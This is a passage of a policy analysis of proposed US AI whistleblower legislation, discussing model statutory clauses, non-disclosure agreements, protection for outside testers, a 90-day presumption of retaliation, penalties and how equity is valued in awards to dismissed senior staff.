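Money also can't replace a visa. Many people at frontier developers may stay in the United States only while their employer sponsors them, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, a set of proposed amendments written in July 2026 for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. One of the visas they mention, the L-1, exists partly for managers and executives. Their amendments would give a whistleblower who credibly shows that retaliation has put her immigration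 status at risk permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending. Under the sixth design, she would need a similar right for some time after judgment, because she would have won her case and still have no employer.

The definition of a "top post" should be narrow, or companies will label every manager's job a top post. It could cover only the chief executive and her direct reports with company-wide authority. A head of safety who reports to the chief scientist would then keep her right to reinstatement.

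The same rule should apply to temporary orders. Gitau and colleagues want courts to be able to keep a whistleblower in her position during the lawsuit if there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated. If she holds a top post, a judge could instead order the company to keep paying her and let her shares vest while she stays at home.

### Clauses for the statute

The supporting clauses would fit naturally in the federal bill, which Legal 500 described as still pending on 5 November 2026. In June, two of its sponsors had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The model clauses below are illustrations and do not come from the pending bill.

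The first clause separates reports of danger from policy disagreements, much as federal law does for government employees:

> Disagreement with a lawful decision is not a protected disclosure. Information in the same communication remains protected if the person reasonably believes it is evidence of a violation of law or of a specific and substantial danger to the public.

The second sentence covers letters that mix protected disclosures with other criticism. If a vice president writes two pages about the company's greed and one about a failed containment test, the page about the test is still protected. The company may dismiss her for the other two pages if it can prove that it would have done so for those pages alone.

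The bill has no such clause. It protects people who report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, a phrase that could cause trouble for both sides. Gitau and colleagues want to delete the phrase. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. They also argue that nobody knows what an "appropriate" response is, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any cosmetic measure.

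They somewhat overstate the burden of proof, because the bill also protects reports of conduct that the whistleblower "reasonably believes" is a violation. She could win without proving that the response was inadequate. But the phrase creates another problem for senior staff, who are often the first to warn the chief executive. When the head of safety first tells him about a danger, the company hasn't yet had a chance to respond, so it hasn't failed to do so. The company could argue that the bill doesn't protect her until the chief executive has ignored her.

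Deleting the phrase would be better for senior staff. The best reason to keep it is that it stops an employee from reporting a danger the company is already dealing with properly. The reasonable-belief test can prevent most of those reports, since an employee who knows that engineers have fixed a fault can't reasonably believe that it is still dangerous.

The next clause would prevent disputes like the one over the manager rule:

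> A disclosure is protected whether or not making it was part of the person's job.

California's section 1102.5 already covers disclosures that are part of an employee's job duties. The U.S. Senate bill doesn't address them, so a federal court would have to decide whether a head of safety's routine warnings are protected.

A statute that gives any weight to rank also needs a rule about changes of title:

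> A person's rights depend on the work she did when she made the disclosure. No later change in her title, duties or contract reduces them.

Without this clause, a company could promote a whistleblower into an excluded post and dismiss her a month later. The clause matters least in the first design, where rank has no effect, and most in the third and fourth. The sixth design needs it too, because a company might otherwise promote a researcher to a top post to avoid reinstating her. Because the clause refers to a researcher's work and not her title, it also stops a company from evading the law by calling all its researchers vice presidents before anyone has reported anything.

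### Contracts, secrets and legal advice

Under the bill, whistleblowers cannot waive their rights by contract. The Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025), who is one of the bill's sponsors, says AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements currently discourage people from going to the government.

Gitau and colleagues object that the bill helps only those who know their rights. An executive who has signed a broad promise to stay silent may never ask a lawyer whether it is valid. Gitau and colleagues would copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which makes it unlawful to impede someone from reporting to the SEC, even if nobody stays silent as a result. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, including one that led to an $18 million penalty.

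The proposed wording would forbid a developer to "discourage" protected activity, and it covers any agreement that someone could reasonably understand as restricting that activity. A manager who asked his staff to raise problems internally before calling the attorney general might break that rule. To prevent this, the statute could let employers recommend internal channels as long as they don't require them. A developer that had copied an ordinary confidentiality agreement from another industry would almost certainly break the rule too, but it could easily avoid this by adding a sentence saying that the agreement doesn't prevent reports to the authorities.

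The clause should mention individual contracts as well as company policies. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a ban on any "rule, regulation, or policy" against whistleblowing probably wouldn't reach individual non-disclosure agreements. This gap affects senior staff most because they negotiate their own terms.

A statute has to preserve some confidentiality. The Institute for Law & AI observes that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets just by hiring someone who knew them. A workable clause would cancel confidentiality promises only for protected disclosures, so staff still could not share confidential information with rivals or, in most cases, the press.

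Gitau and colleagues would go further and protect some public statements. A whistleblower could go public if she had already reported the matter and nobody had taken adequate action within a reasonable time, if she reasonably believed the danger was imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that reporting it would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. This protection would not cover classified information.

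An executive who has lost an argument will usually think that nobody has taken adequate action. Without a clause on policy disagreement in the statute, a vice president for products could try to claim that her newspaper interview was a protected disclosure. Publishing details of a dangerous AI capability could also help others reproduce it. If a legislature wants to protect public statements by senior staff, requiring them to report to an authority first would be safer, unless the danger is imminent.

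The bill protects only a "lawful act", which creates a risk for people who hold secrets. The chief scientist who reports the biological weapon may need to attach results that count as trade secrets, but the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies only to suspected violations of law. The company could argue that attaching them was unlawful and that the bill therefore did not protect her. Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to confidential reports of danger that the statute protects.

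The same word could defeat the general counsel. If she breached her professional duties by sending her legal advice to the attorney general, the company would say that her act wasn't lawful. The bill doesn't mention legal privilege, so a court would have to work out the answer. A clause could give her a limited right to disclose:

> A lawyer may report a client's confidential information to an authority if her professional rules allow it, or if she reasonably believes the report is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. She may reveal only what is necessary for that purpose.

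The American Bar Association's model rules already let lawyers reveal confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, even when no crime is involved. California's rule is narrower, so the clause would mainly help lawyers there. The general counsel in the example should still leave out the memo if she can, because the attorney general needs to know what the model does and can usually learn that without reading what she told the board about the company's legal exposure. The statute should fully protect her when she goes to the board, because the company is her client and she reveals nothing to outsiders.

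### Widening the bill to outside testers

Gitau and colleagues' main amendment on who is covered would extend the bill to people the developer doesn't employ. Independent organisations often test developers' models under unpaid partnerships. One of their researchers might find that the developer had published only its favourable results, or had designed a test that was bound to understate what the model could do. The bill covers a company's employees and paid contractors, so it probably wouldn't stop the developer from punishing her.

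The protection would cover any person or organisation that a developer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or to safety information about it. It would also bind any company that could use a written contract to influence the person's work for the developer.

Broad definitions of who is protected have good precedents. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many without considering the warning, because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries, and in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors.

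However, the proposed wording is very broad. It could cover a bank that tries out an unreleased model before buying it, or an investor who reads a safety report under a confidentiality agreement. Either could threaten to sue if the developer ended the relationship soon after a complaint. Developers also need to be able to cut off access for security reasons. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of use can be a fair reason to cut someone off, but worry that a company will use those terms to exclude testers who find something inconvenient. It would be better to cover only people and organisations given access to test, audit or advise on the system's safety.

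The amendment doesn't mention directors. It might cover some of them by accident, because an outside director's letter of appointment may promise her access to safety information. She could also argue that the bill's list of covered individuals is incomplete, because it says the term "includes" employees and contractors. Neither argument is strong enough to rely on. A statute that names directors should also say what they can recover if they don't get their seats back.

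### A 90-day presumption of retaliation

Gitau and colleagues would also presume that a company was retaliating if it acted against a whistleblower within 90 days of her disclosure. The company could rebut the presumption with evidence. They copied the idea from California's SB 497, which took effect in January 2024. Hinshaw's *The 12 Days of California Labor and Employment Series* describes the law as covering reports of wage, hour and equal-pay violations.

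According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), an analysis of that bill, the presumption applies once an employee shows that the employer knew about her complaint and acted against her within 90 days. The employer must then produce evidence of a legitimate reason. An employer who catches a worker stealing the day after she complains can easily rebut the presumption and dismiss her. The bill's author argued that employees need this help because they can't see the employer's evidence, and noted that just over 90 percent of retaliation complaints to the state's Labor Commissioner had failed. Some of those complaints were presumably weak, so the figure doesn't show how many victims lost for lack of evidence.

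Employers replied that courts already consider timing. They cited *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), in which the Supreme Court referred to earlier cases where a three-month gap was too long to suggest retaliation. They also argued that a pay rise or promotion between the complaint and the punishment can make retaliation less likely. According to SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, they warned that a presumption "simply allows claims to proceed that should not be moving forward".

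Employment Law Worldview's *Amendments to California Anti-Retaliation Laws Facilitate Employee Lawsuits* suggests that the presumption may not change much, since it eases only the employee's first step and some courts already accept close timing as evidence. The same is probably true of the federal bill, under which a whistleblower would already need to show only that her report was a contributing factor.

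The presumption fits senior staff badly in some respects. A head of safety who sends the chief executive a critical memo every month would always be within 90 days of a protected disclosure, so the company could never discipline her without first disproving retaliation. A finance chief who expects to lose her job next week could also gain the presumption by writing one letter.

The presumption might also miss real retaliation. In the best-documented case won by a senior officer, Bio-Rad dismissed Sanford Wadler, its general counsel, 107 days after its chief executive learned of his memo, which would have been too late for the presumption to apply.

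If Congress adopts the presumption, it should limit the presumption to reports made to an authority or the board, which are less frequent than a head of safety's ordinary memos. It could also withhold the presumption when dated records show that the company had begun dismissal proceedings before it learned of the report. In *Breeden*, the Supreme Court held that an employer's going ahead with something it was already considering is no evidence of retaliation. The finance chief could still sue, but she would need evidence beyond the date of her letter.

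Congress would also have to say how the presumption fits with the bill's burden of proof. In California's version, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it, once the employer gives a reason for its action, the employee has to show that the reason is a pretext. Under the federal bill, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. The clause should state that the presumption replaces the employee's initial showing and leaves the employer's burden unchanged.

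Gitau and colleagues also want penalties, including fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could have to pay $200 million. Executives who deliberately retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the whistleblower had reported a substantial and specific danger. Most AI safety whistleblowers would be reporting such a danger, so five years could easily become the normal maximum. Fines complement the sixth design well because they go to the government and so don't encourage weak claims. The threat of prison is more likely than a fine to make a chief executive keep a vice president whom he has good reason to dismiss, even if prosecutions are rare.

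### What a dismissed vice president would receive

The bill gives a successful whistleblower twice her back pay, with interest, but doesn't specify whether back pay includes equity (shares or similar rights in the company). Equity usually vests over several years, so staff earn it gradually by staying.

Suppose a developer dismisses a vice president who earns a salary of $600,000. She also has an $8 million grant of shares that would have vested evenly over the next four years. She finds no other job, the share price stays the same, and she wins her case after 18 months.

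She has lost $900,000 in salary, which the bill doubles to $1.8 million. In the same period, $3 million of her shares would have vested, at $2 million a year. The size of her award depends on how the court treats those shares.

| Treatment of the $3 million in shares | Award for salary | Award for shares | Total before interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court ignores them | $1.8 million | $0 | $1.8 million |
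| The court awards them once, as compensatory damages | $1.8 million | $3 million | $4.8 million |
| The court counts them as back pay and doubles them | $1.8 million | $6 million | $7.8 million |

Her loss up to the judgment is $3.9 million. If the court ignored her shares, double back pay would cover less than half of it.

Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably allows courts to count unvested equity, but they want it to say so because courts have sometimes called such losses speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, a California court held that stock options are not "wages". The court was interpreting the state's Labor Code, so its decision doesn't settle what "back pay" means in a federal statute, but a company's lawyers would certainly cite it. Gitau and colleagues would add "equity or equity-like compensation" to the back pay that the bill doubles. They argue that uncertainty about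 equity discourages senior staff most, and that a payment of $600,000 means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation.

The award should include equity, but doubling it is harder to justify. If the share price had doubled during the 18 months, the vice president's award would rise from $7.8 million to $13.8 million, although the company had treated her no worse. A large award also makes weak claims more attractive. For an executive with a one-in-five chance of winning, the expected award would be $360,000 if the court ignored equity and $1.56 million if the court doubled it. Awarding the shares once would restore what she lost, and the legislature could add fines for further deterrence.

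The other $5 million of her grant had not vested by the time of the judgment. If she got her job back, she could earn it by working, but if she received money instead, the court would have to estimate how long she would have stayed. If the estimate was one more year, her loss would be $2 million in shares and $600,000 in salary. If it was the remaining two and a half years, her loss would be $5 million in shares and $1.5 million in salary. Gitau and colleagues mention accelerated vesting, which would give her the shares immediately, as a way to reward reporting. This would be simple, but it would pay her for years of work she might never have done, so an estimate is fairer.

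Many of the people most likely to report would receive less than these figures suggest, because courts usually subtract what a dismissed employee earns elsewhere. If a rival hired the vice president the next week on the same salary, her lost salary would be close to zero, even when doubled. The rival's shares might also replace some of her lost equity. These deductions lower the company's cost when a famous researcher leaves, and direct most of the money to executives who can't find similar work.

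A court could avoid some of the difficulty of valuing a private company by ordering it to give the whistleblower the shares themselves. But Sayidali and colleagues point out that staff can often sell such shares only in sales the company organises. The order would therefore have to let her take part in those sales on the same terms as current employees.

Sayidali and colleagues also want the bill to say that taking back a whistleblower's equity is retaliation. The bill already forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which may cover this, but departing executives would have to risk their equity on that reading. The added sentence should cover blocked sales as well as cancelled shares. A company could still take shares back for real misconduct if it proved that it would have done so without the disclosure.
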